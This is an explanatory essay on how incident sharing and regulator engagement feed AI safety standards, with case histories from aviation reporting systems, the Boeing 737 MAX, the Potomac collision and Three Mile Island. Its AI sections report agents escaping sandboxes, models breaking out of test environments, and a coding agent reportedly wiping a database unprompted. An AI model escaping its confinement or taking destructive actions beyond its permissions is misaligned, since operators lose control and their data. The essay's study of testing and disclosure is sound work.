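# Transparency and regulator engagement in the making of AI safety standards

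## What a safety standard needs to know and who knows it

A safety standard is a documented, agreed requirement or method for making a system acceptably safe, or for showing that it is. Aircraft makers, reactor operators and drug companies have followed such standards for decades, some voluntary and some legally binding, and governments and standards bodies are now writing them for artificial intelligence (AI). The entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines the general term as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" for common and repeated use. According to a note in the entry, standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. Experience is the difficult part for AI, because most of what anyone knows about how an advanced model fails comes from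 running it, and this is mostly done by the company that built it.

Economists call this gap an information asymmetry, meaning that one party, here usually the developer, knows much more about the risk than the others. Two practices can narrow it. Stakeholder transparency means that those who hold safety-relevant information share it with others who have a stake, publicly or in confidence. Regulator engagement is regular contact between developers and public authorities about risks, tests and draft rules, before and after a product's release. Whether either practice leads to better standards depends on what goes into a standard.

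### From a failure to a standard

One hazard is that AI agents sometimes escape from their sandboxes. An agent is a model that carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Operators usually confine it to a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with limited access to outside systems. The event is an incident if the agent causes harm or acts outside its limits, and a near miss if it could have caused harm but did not. A test designer needs to know the agent's task and permissions, whether anybody had attacked it, and what it did once outside.

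Public reports supply some of the information a safety standard needs. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and similar systems. In 92 of them the system failed without an attacker, and 87 of those failures had real consequences. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent-security products, compare the catalogue with InjecAgent, a security test with 1,054 cases. In every case, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. A perfect score would not show whether an agent might wipe a database unprompted, as a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly did in July 2025.

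The next step is a testing protocol, a written procedure that others can repeat, covering what to test, under what conditions and how to score it. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, includes in the protocol the choice of test items, how prompts are worded, how the model is queried and how its outputs are scored. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and has no regulatory powers, has written such a test for escapes. In the test, described in AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (2026), agents face 18 scenarios, each with a known type of weakness, inside a second sandbox that keeps a successful escape harmless. The institute published these scenarios and kept a further set private. It drew on public literature on computer security and on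 access to the models. The test measures whether an agent can escape when told to, not whether it would do so unasked. The 92 failures without an attacker are a reason to test for that too.

A standard needs a test and a threshold for the test's score. The *US/TAG Glossary*, a list of terms for people who work on standards, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, so somebody has to decide how many escapes in how many runs are unacceptable. Applying that threshold requires a failure rate, and therefore a denominator. Incident catalogues have no denominator, as Kumar and colleagues stress about their own. Developers have denominators in their logs, but their published results are often hard to use. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares several developers' published results and finds that one counts tasks, with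 thirty attempts at each, and another records a success if any of between 5 and 30 attempts succeeds. Neither count is a number of independent trials. A reported 0% with no denominator does not even establish that there were zero failures.

Once a standard has been drafted, its writers need to hear objections, such as that the procedure costs too much, misses a kind of failure, or gives different answers in different laboratories. People who have run similar tests are best placed to raise them. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published draft guidance on automated testing of language models and gave the public 60 days to comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) attributes the recommended practices partly to CAISI's work with leading American AI organisations.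 Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responded with its researchers' recent findings on the reliability of agents.

NIST's document is voluntary guidance. For a voluntary consensus standard, a private standards organisation must also adopt the text through an open procedure, and users then choose whether to follow it. For information technology, the two main international bodies required approval by at least 75% of the national bodies voting, according to ISO/IEC (1994).

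Standards need revision after adoption, and this is unusually demanding for AI. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the UK AISI test, had to update its results because a newer model saturated the public version of the test within about two months. The model scored so high that the test had no room left to measure anything stronger. The comment period on the NIST draft is also two months long.

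### What one developer cannot see

Suppose that all agents of one kind share a fault that makes them leave the sandbox in one of every 10,000 runs on average. The chance of seeing a fault of rate p at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer that makes 3,000 runs therefore has about a 26% chance of seeing this fault, while five developers that each make 3,000 runs and pool their results have about a 78% chance.

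Pooling creates no new runs, though, so the chance that at least one of the five sees the fault is 78% with or without it. With pooling, more people learn about the fault, and they can recognize sooner that a single odd result is part of a pattern.

| | One developer, 3,000 runs | Five developers, nothing shared | Five developers, 15,000 pooled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sees the fault at least once | 26% | 78% | 78% |
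| Someone sees it at least twice | 4% | 17% | 44% |
| All five learn of it | n/a | 0.1% | 78% |
| Upper bound on the rate if no run fails | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 each | 1 in 5,000 |

An engineer can dismiss one strange run as a glitch. A second is much harder to ignore, but it will probably happen at a different company, so engineers may not connect the two unless companies pool their reports. News of a failure also helps other companies know where to look. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own runs and found six of concern, according to the count quoted by the blogger Willison (2026). The earliest of the six was from April.

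The last row of the table comes from the rule of three. If n independent runs produce no failure, the highest failure rate ε still compatible with that result at 95% confidence solves (1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so ε is roughly 3/n. Drug-safety specialists apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a tester needs 29,956 runs to have less than a 5% chance of missing a fault that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 runs. The largest of the eight public test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 items.

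The bound is easy to misread. Ten clean runs leave open any failure rate up to about 26%, but that does not mean the eleventh run has a 26% chance of failing. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) makes this point and adds that if a human approved each of the ten actions, the bound covers the failure rate under supervision, while the operator wants to know the rate without supervision.

The arithmetic also leans on two assumptions, both of them generous. One is that the runs are independent. Test writers often produce many variants of a few templates, and an agent that handles one variant will tend to handle its siblings. With 25 variants per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the standard correction that Kaur uses shrinks the sample to 29% of its nominal size. The 15,000 pooled runs are then worth about 4,400, and the chance of seeing the fault drops from 78% to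 roughly 36%. (Kaur treats this kind of substitution as a rough guide only.)

The other assumption is that all five systems share the fault. If only one developer's agent has it, the other 12,000 runs contain no evidence about it, and the pooled average can make that agent look safer than it is. Pooling also requires some agreement on the protocol, because the five developers have to count the same thing. If one records an escape when the agent reaches the internet and another only when it accesses somebody else's computer, their totals can't be meaningfully combined.

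Testers would recognise the fault discussed so far, but *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) deals with kinds of failure that nobody has yet seen. Its method puts an upper limit on the chance that the next run brings a new kind of failure, and the limit stays valid however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops. An ordinary 95% bound loses its guarantee if the tester keeps checking and stops when the result looks good. The basic method also assumes independent inputs. In the paper's set-up, a longer list of known failures can only lower the chance of a new kind, and other companies' failures would lengthen the list.

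### Why developers keep failures to themselves

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) made an early and fairly complete case for reporting on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Reporting was meant to make governments, companies and outside experts aware of the risks, give developers an incentive to adopt better safety practices, and let policymakers understand the technology well enough to regulate it. Under the proposal, developers would give details of training and deployment only to governments. They would share test results and information about incidents, near misses and safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well, but a developer would have to contribute information to receive any.

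Little of this had become routine two years later. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field, ranks information and incident sharing second in importance among its proposals. It says lessons from failures are learned in isolation and shared inconsistently, if at all. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), developers and the businesses that use their models know their own failures in depth but know little about anyone else's.

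AI companies have reasons to keep quiet about incidents. A plaintiff can use an incident report in court, and a competitor can learn from it how the product works. Companies lose customers when they disclose bad news, especially if their rivals disclose nothing. A precise account of an escape may also help an attacker. Antitrust law is another worry, since rivals that exchange information can look like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter safety cooperation even where the fear has little legal basis.

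A simple inequality captures the decision. A company reports a failure when

B > q × L

where B is the company's own benefit from reporting, L is the loss it suffers if someone uses the report against it, and q is the probability of that. The right-hand side is the expected penalty. Suppose a report is worth $1 million to the company and $20 million to everyone else, and carries a 10% chance of a $50 million lawsuit. The expected penalty is $5 million, so the company stays silent, although the report would do far more good than harm. The $20 million does not enter into its calculation at all.

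Most proposals for more openness change one of these terms. The reciprocity rule of Kolt and colleagues raises B. Removing the company's name from a report lowers q. A liability safe harbour, which is a legal promise not to punish those who report, lowers L. American aviation has a similar rule that spares pilots a penalty for mistakes they report themselves. A legal duty to report adds a term. If silence brings a fine F with probability d, the company reports when B + d × F > q × L. But Kolt and colleagues warn that requiring developers to disclose safety test results may deter some from testing rigorously, since a company that doesn't look for escapes will have none to report.

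### Four channels

Information can leave the company by four routes. Publication reaches everyone but tends to carry the least information. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outputs and trials.

Confidential reports can contain information that a company would never publish, but outsiders cannot check them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, but Felstead found very few public details about how it works.

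An outside tester with access to the system can run the model and count its failures directly, without relying on the developer's account. Testing done before release is a form of pre-deployment evaluation. The tester still needs the developer's consent unless a law requires the developer to give access.

In joint drafting, developers, officials and other experts write the test together. This can bring in practical knowledge that never reaches a report, such as which settings make a capable model look weak. It also poses the most obvious risk of regulatory capture, the bending of rules or regulators towards the interests of the regulated industry, because the developers whose products have to pass the test are often the ones who know most about it.

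### What "precondition" can mean

The claim that transparency is a precondition for good safety standards can mean any of three things, and evidence for one gives little support to the other two.

The first claim is that a good standard requires shared information. The weak form is hard to dispute, since nobody can write a test for a failure they have never heard of or imagined. The stronger form is that the information must come from developers' private records. UK AISI's escape test is some evidence against this, because its designers worked from weaknesses that security researchers had already made public, although they did need the models. But a published list of weaknesses doesn't show how often agents leave their sandboxes in ordinary use, so a standard's threshold may depend on private records even where its test does not.

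The second claim, that shared information is enough, is the least plausible of the three. According to Kolt and colleagues, a government recipient needs secure storage, technical competence, independence, and the authority and resources to respond before a report is any use to it.

The third claim is that sharing must come before rules. The rival view is that a binding rule may come first and produce the information. Felstead, who mainly favours voluntary cooperation between companies, credits colleagues with observing that the European Union's AI Act can act as a "forcing function", because it obliges providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report. The inequality also supports this view. When a company gains little from sharing and risks a large lawsuit, goodwill will not be enough to make it share, but a fine might. Kolt and colleagues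 also allow for this approach, with safe harbours, public money for government expertise, and sanctions for false reports.

Legislators who act without information may regulate the wrong thing. Kolt and colleagues point out that early drafts of the AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots. But this risk is much greater for some rules than others. Setting a standard for sandbox security requires detailed knowledge of how agents escape, while requiring companies to report escapes takes little more than knowing which companies run agents. A legislature could reasonably pass the reporting rule years before anyone is able to write the security standard, and the reports would then provide information for writing it.

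The record of industries that have tried it shows which order works and whether the information ends up in a standard at all. The same four questions apply to each industry and to AI: what information was shared, who received it, what protected those who shared it, and which standard or test changed as a result.

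## Confidential reports and pooled flight data in aviation

### A near miss that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia, about 25 nautical miles short of Dulles airport, and all 92 people on board died. A controller had cleared the flight for its approach while it was still 44 miles out, without naming a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much nearer the runway. The controller assumed that the crew would keep to the higher altitudes on their chart. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), neither man understood what the other was planning. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates American air accidents and has no power to make rules.)

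About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misread the same clearance on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. The airline was United, according to NASA ASRS, the reporting system that grew out of the crash. United heard about the near miss through its anonymous safety programme and warned its own pilots, but no warning reached TWA's. Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept unsafe events from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, because they feared punishment. The witnesses asked for a reporting system with immunity.

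NASA's accounts of the crash centre on the near miss, but the NTSB also found that the FAA had known for several years that the wording was ambiguous. The US Air Force and TWA had pointed out that pilots might think "cleared for the approach" meant they could descend without restriction. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to act as a contributing factor. A reporting system could have passed United's warning to TWA's pilots, but the FAA would have learned little from it.

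### How a report reaches someone who can act

The FAA opened a reporting programme in May 1975 and received the reports itself. The FAA promised on its original form not to discipline reporters who came forward within five days. But reporters still had to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, and within a year the FAA had moved the job of receiving reports to NASA, which cannot punish anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the FAA funds and NASA runs, opened on 15 April 1976. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing with the White House budget office, argues that reports keep coming because the recipient is neither the reporter's employer nor the enforcement authority.

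Anyone involved in flying can file a report. *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (NASA ASRS, 2026) counts 8,846 reports in February 2026, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and 266 from controllers. ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and has received over 2.3 million since 1976. Most reports now go to an airline first. According to the agency's filing, ASRS receives about 126,000 reports a year, and airlines forward 107,100 of them (85%) electronically from their own reporting programmes. For those reports, the reporter has to trust the airline's programme as well as NASA.

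An ASRS analyst, typically a pilot or a retired controller or mechanic, first reads the report for hazards. At this stage, ASRS alerts the people responsible if a hazard looks critical, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB's report on a collision near Washington. The analysts then merge reports of the same event, remove names and any detail that could identify the reporter, and add codes that make the text searchable. ASRS sends the reporter back the part of the form with their name on it as proof of filing. A selection of the anonymized reports goes into a public database that starts in 1988.

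ASRS sends an alert to whoever has authority over the hazard. Past alerts have concerned ambiguous taxiway signs at a Louisiana airport and a faulty autopilot part in a Boeing 747. ASRS issued 36 alerts in February 2026, including 13 about airports and 8 about air traffic control. Over fifty years it has issued more than 8,150, or about one for every 280 reports. Recipients decide what to do, and ASRS can't order a repair. It also doesn't verify the reports, as NASA ASRS's *ASRS Database Online* warns its users. Processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 per report.

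Some of this material has ended up in binding rules. According to the anniversary newsletter, ASRS provided "considerable input" to the sterile cockpit rule of 1981, which is still in force and bars airline crews from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. The newsletter also traces the origins of the onboard collision-avoidance system TCAS to ASRS. An anniversary newsletter is likely to present its own programme favourably, and "considerable input" is hard to measure.

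ASRS is much less useful for estimating how often events occur. NASA ASRS cautions that near misses may look more common in one area than another simply because pilots there know the programme better. The number of reports is only a minimum for the number of events. Standard-writers can learn from the reports that a hazard exists and how it unfolds, but they need other data to calculate its rate.

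### What the immunity covers

A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it can still face an FAA case. Federal regulations bar the agency from using the ASRS report in enforcement, but it may learn of the violation from radar or from a controller and proceed on that evidence. If it proves the violation, it waives the fine or suspension on four conditions, which CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* and Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program* set out between them:

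- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

Under this limited-use protection, the recipient may not use a safety report to penalise the reporter, but independent investigation remains possible. Several proposals for AI incident reporting copy it. In the reporting inequality, confidentiality lowers q and the waiver lowers L, but neither falls to zero. The waiver removes the penalty but not the finding of violation, as the law firm Shackelford explains, and that finding rules out another waiver for five years. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. If someone reports one anyway, NASA passes the report to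 the authorities with the reporter's name attached, according to NASA ASRS.

The waiver also protects people, not companies. An airline that has broken a rule can instead use the voluntary disclosure programme that the FAA has offered since the 1990s.

### Reports inside the airline and data from the aircraft

The airline programmes that feed ASRS follow a common model, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). Employees report to a committee of representatives from the company's management, the union and the FAA. The regulator therefore helps review reports, which the design of ASRS deliberately avoids. The committee accepts a report if it is timely and detailed enough to evaluate, and if any violation was inadvertent and involved no gross negligence, crime, substance abuse or falsification. Nobody may use an accepted report as grounds for discipline, and federal rules shield it from public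 disclosure. The committee can also order a fix, or at least press for one, because its members include the people who would carry it out.

A 2017 case in the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) shows how confidential reports can reveal hazards. An airline crew landed on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower and reported itself through ASAP. During the investigation, the pilots explained that they could see only the taxiway lights. Water had flooded an electrical box and put out the runway lights. An enforcement case would have established that the crew landed in the wrong place, but it might not have found the flooded box before the next crew arrived.

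Flight recorders can capture problems that nobody notices or chooses to report. Many airlines routinely download recorder data and search it for events such as unstable approaches or collision alerts, under a programme called Flight Operational Quality Assurance. Since about 2007, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) has pooled these data with ASAP reports, controllers' reports and radar tracks. Airlines send their data to MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the government, rather than to the FAA. MITRE removes identities and returns combined results through dashboards that let an airline compare itself with the rest.

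ASIAS had 42 participants in 2012 and more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. The NTSB says it can draw on recorder data from more than 32 million flights and radar data from more than 120 million. These data provide the denominator that ASRS lacks, so analysts can calculate how many approaches in 10,000 set off a given alarm. Only those who contribute may use the proprietary part of ASIAS, in line with the principle of reciprocity that Kolt and colleagues proposed for AI developers.

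Confidentiality on this scale also limits accident investigators. The NTSB, whose job is to find hazards before they kill people, cannot freely search ASIAS, the largest collection of evidence about them. Under a 2012 agreement, it may request ASIAS data only about specific accidents involving US air carriers. The ASIAS executive board must approve each request, and the NTSB may not publish what it receives without the board's consent.

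### How pooled data became agreed measures

Accidents killed 380 people on US airlines in 1996, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*. In February 1997, a White House commission under Vice President Al Gore set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years, according to *A Stellar CAST* (Matthews, 2007). The FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) the same year to pursue that goal. CAST brings together airlines, manufacturers, unions and officials. Its joint analysis teams studied why a given type of accident kept happening, and its joint implementation teams turned the remedies into measures that airlines could carry out. *Safer Skies*, published by ALPA, the main pilots' union, lists this division of labour among the reasons for CAST's success.

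CAST began with accident records. As accidents grew rarer, the team could learn less from these records, and it moved to data from ordinary flights. By 2018 it had adopted more than 100 measures, which it calls safety enhancements, and had based the latest 22 on ASIAS data.

After the crash of Flight 514, the FAA ordered airlines to install ground proximity warning systems by December 1975. That requirement came from an accident investigation, not from confidential reports. Later systems, known as TAWS, compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. As of early 2009, no aircraft with a functioning TAWS had flown into the ground under its pilots' control, according to AeroSafety World (2009).

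Voluntary reports then revealed a problem that crash investigators could not have seen, because there were no crashes to investigate. Pilots were getting warnings that they thought were wrong or overcautious, and were starting to discount them. ASIAS analysts worked out which conditions set off the alarm when the aircraft was in no danger. CAST used these findings to write two safety enhancements, and reports of nuisance alerts fell. The FAA gives no figures for the fall, and pilots might also have grown tired of reporting. Still, it is unusually clear how the pilots' complaints led to a cause and then to a remedy.

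Airlines adopt CAST's measures voluntarily, but the FAA expects each airline to assess the risks that CAST and ASIAS identify. FAA inspectors check whether airlines have done so, and an airline that has ignored the risks may face closer surveillance. Since March 2018, every scheduled US airline has also had to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling its own hazards. By law, an airline must therefore consider the problem but can choose the remedy. This suits an industry whose members fly different aircraft on different routes, but it works less well where one party's remedy fails unless everyone else adopts it too.

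### How much of the 83% belongs to data sharing

Supporters of the model often cite the 83% fall in the fatality risk of US commercial aviation between 1998 and 2008. The FAA's 2018 article gives this figure and attributes the fall to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". People who repeat the figure tend to leave out these other causes.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) measures fatality risk in full planeload equivalents. A crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1 and a crash that kills a tenth of them as 0.1, whatever the size of the aircraft. Dividing the total by the number of flights gives a rate. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) contains 65 accidents that add up to 13.9 planeloads, or about 0.6 a year. A single crash can change such a small total considerably, so the result depends heavily on which years are included.

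The death counts make this plain. American airlines had 1 death in 1998 and 3 in 2008, so a direct comparison of the two years would show the toll tripling. The 83% must rest on some broader baseline, which the FAA's article does not give. Averages over three years are hardly more stable:

| Years | Deaths per year on US airlines | Change to 2006–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996 | 262 | down 93% |
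| 1997–1999 | 7 | up 157% |
| 2006–2008 | 18 | |

Flying was also becoming safer before CAST. The risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has halved roughly every ten years for five decades, according to research that Werfelman (2024) reports. If risk would have fallen from 100 to 50 without CAST and instead fell to 17, it ended 66% below the trend. That is still a large difference, but better engines, better cockpit displays, new rules and luck could each explain part of it. The comparison could also understate the effect of data sharing, because ASRS had been running since 1976 and may have contributed to the trend. We can't observe how safe American airlines would have been without these programmes. The nuisance-alert case is better evidence than the 83% drop, although it concerns a much smaller effect.

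### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

ASRS, ASAP and ASIAS collect information about what happens when people operate aircraft. The FAA gets information about what a manufacturer learns while designing an aircraft through certification, in which the company has to show that its product meets the rules. That route failed for the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high.

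In their final report on the aircraft, published in September 2020, the majority staff of the US House transportation committee found that Boeing had withheld a simulator result from 2012. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and described the outcome as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Some Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf knew of the result and did not pass it on. In 2013 Boeing staff discussed presenting MCAS to outsiders as an extension of an existing system, because a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. In 2016 the company asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had made the software more powerful at low speed.

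Boeing had a financial reason to stay silent because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. Immunity for individuals who report honest mistakes does not protect a company from such a loss. An AI company deciding whether to disclose a bad test result is closer to Boeing's position than to a pilot's, which is a reason for caution about proposals to copy ASRS and expect developers to volunteer what they know.

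The FAA's ignorance explains only part of the failure. After the first crash, the agency's analysts calculated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months after that analysis. In December 2020, after voluntary disclosure had failed, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical design information to the FAA, with penalties for withholding it.

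### The records of close encounters over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flown by PSA Airlines for American Airlines collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was following Route 4, a published path along the river that crossed the approach to runway 33. Even a helicopter that kept to the 200-foot limit over the eastern bank would have passed only about 75 feet below an aeroplane on the normal glidepath.

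Information about the danger was plentiful. The following records, all from the NTSB's report, concern the area around the airport.

| Record | Close encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' reports (ASAP) | 85 reports, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 reports, January 2011 to August 2023 | FAA air traffic branch, ASIAS |
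| ASRS | 33 reports, 1988 to 2024 | Public |
| Collision-avoidance commands in flight recorders | 78 commands, 2021 to 2024 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Radar tracks analysed by ASIAS | 15,214 events within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA air traffic branch, ASIAS; not widely available |
| Radar tracks in an FAA efficiency system | 348 encounters within 500 feet on Routes 1 and 4, January 2018 to February 2025 | FAA air traffic branch |
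| Army near-miss reports | None, October 2019 to February 2025 | Army |

The largest number, 15,214 events, needs careful interpretation. Pilots near the airport often agreed to keep clear of each other by sight, which the rules allowed, and radar counts do not show when they had done so. The events made up 1.6% of commercial operations there. In 85 of them (the match with the number of pilot reports is a coincidence), the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, so it had no threshold for judging whether the count was too high. One of its systems automatically flagged 874 risky events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers, who looked mostly for broken rules, classed none of them as a near midair collision.

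Airlines had one measure for comparing airports, and by that measure Reagan National looked safer than average. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, issued commands to climb or descend on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights near the airport, against 21.7 nationally. But TCAS suppresses these commands below 900 feet, where aeroplanes approaching runway 33 met helicopters on Route 4. It still gives a milder traffic alert lower down, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport were not set up to record it. ASIAS, which pools data from millions of flights, had identified some risk near two bridges further away, but none at the spot where the aircraft collided.

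Other parties held different parts of the data. PSA saw its own pilots' reports and the ASIAS dashboards, with a delay of three to six months, but not the FAA's radar analyses. The Army took no part in ASIAS and did not monitor recorder data from its helicopters for safety. Helicopter crews often did not learn that they had set off an alarm in an airliner. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) says that one operator that did find out changed its procedures. This is some of the best evidence in the investigation that telling the right people about a hazard leads them to act on it.

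The airport's controllers had understood the hazard for years without these statistics. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group of tower controllers proposed moving Route 4 or removing the stretch beside the airport, and repeated the proposal in later years. The FAA did not adopt it, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation. When they asked instead for warnings on the helicopter chart at the riskiest spots, the FAA replied that such "hotspots" were for ground movements. The air traffic branch had a non-punitive reporting programme, but some of its staff told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist would not talk until her retirement was final.

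The opening sentence of the NTSB's statement of probable cause, quoted in Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, lists the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review routes and available data regularly, its failure to act on recommendations, and the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots to keep apart by sight. The statement then lists the helicopter crew's ineffective visual separation and the tower team's loss of situation awareness. On 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts.

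The NTSB has since asked the FAA to define a close encounter, to publish a database of them, and to notify everyone involved in one while the data still exist. It has also asked for an outside audit of how the air traffic branch shares safety data. The FAA can decline these requests. After a 2019 collision between two sightseeing aircraft in Alaska, the NTSB asked it to require air tour aircraft to carry equipment that picks up the broadcast positions of nearby traffic and warns the pilot. In November 2024 the FAA answered that existing requirements were adequate. In an NTSB simulation of the Washington collision, this equipment would have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact and told them where to look. The alert they received came 19 seconds before impact and consisted only of the words "traffic, traffic".

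## Operators who inspect one another in nuclear power

### A stuck valve at two plants

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the water supply that carries heat away from its reactor's cooling system. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened as intended, but then it stuck open. Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that coolant kept escaping after the pressure had fallen. The operators saw the water level rise in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the system's pressure. Steam elsewhere was pushing water into the tank, but they concluded that the reactor had plenty of water and interfered with the emergency pumps that were adding more. After about 20 minutes they closed a backup valve. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and the event had no serious consequences.

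On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox, but it was running near full power. A light in the control room went out when the system signaled the valve to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. They also misread the rising water level and cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted more than two hours, and the core was severely damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), known as the Kemeny Commission, concluded that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had left the pumps alone. Little radiation escaped, and the commission expected either no cancer deaths or too few to detect.

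The warning from Davis-Besse travelled much further than the one before the crash of TWA Flight 514, which had stayed inside one airline. Thirteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote that the same event at full power would quite possibly have damaged the fuel. He asked the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. An engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, analysed the problem independently and sent the manufacturer a report in April 1978. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply and never told its other customers. It had also not told them that relief valves had stuck open nine times at its plants. One of those failures was at Three Mile Island, where the owner responded by installing the misleading light.

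The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, did no better. One of its inspectors spent about five months trying to interest his superiors in what the Davis-Besse operators had done. He finally took it to two of the agency's commissioners a week before the accident. The NRC published a description of the event but filed it under "valve malfunction" and left out that the operators had interrupted the emergency cooling.

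Even a good notice might have achieved little at Three Mile Island. Analysts with no nuclear background screened the reports from other plants, which could take months to reach the training department. The department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. According to the Kemeny Commission, the NRC was accumulating vast amounts of operating data but had no systematic way to look for patterns in them. The industry needed people to work out which reports mattered and check that plants had acted on them.

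### Inspectors on loan

The commission asked the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and to review operating experience from every plant. The utilities gave both jobs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body they founded in December 1979. Every company that operates a nuclear plant in the United States is a member.

Through its reporting network, INPO collects accounts of significant events, analyses them and sends out the lessons. Nobody did this kind of work for the Davis-Besse valve. INPO's analysts ask plant employees for candid comments, and INPO distributes the resulting reports to its members, some other companies in the industry and the NRC, on condition that the recipients don't pass them on.

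INPO also inspects plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), which considered INPO as a model for oil companies, described these inspections as of about 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. A team of about 20 people visited each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers from other utilities who had come for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site watching people work and handle simulated emergencies, and took another week or two to write and review its findings. INPO posted lessons of general use on a private website without naming the plant. The inspectors on loan also spread information by taking what they had seen back to their employers.

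All this cost $99 million in 2010, or a little under $1 million per reactor. INPO paid salaries comparable to the industry's, which government agencies often cannot do, so it could hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected.

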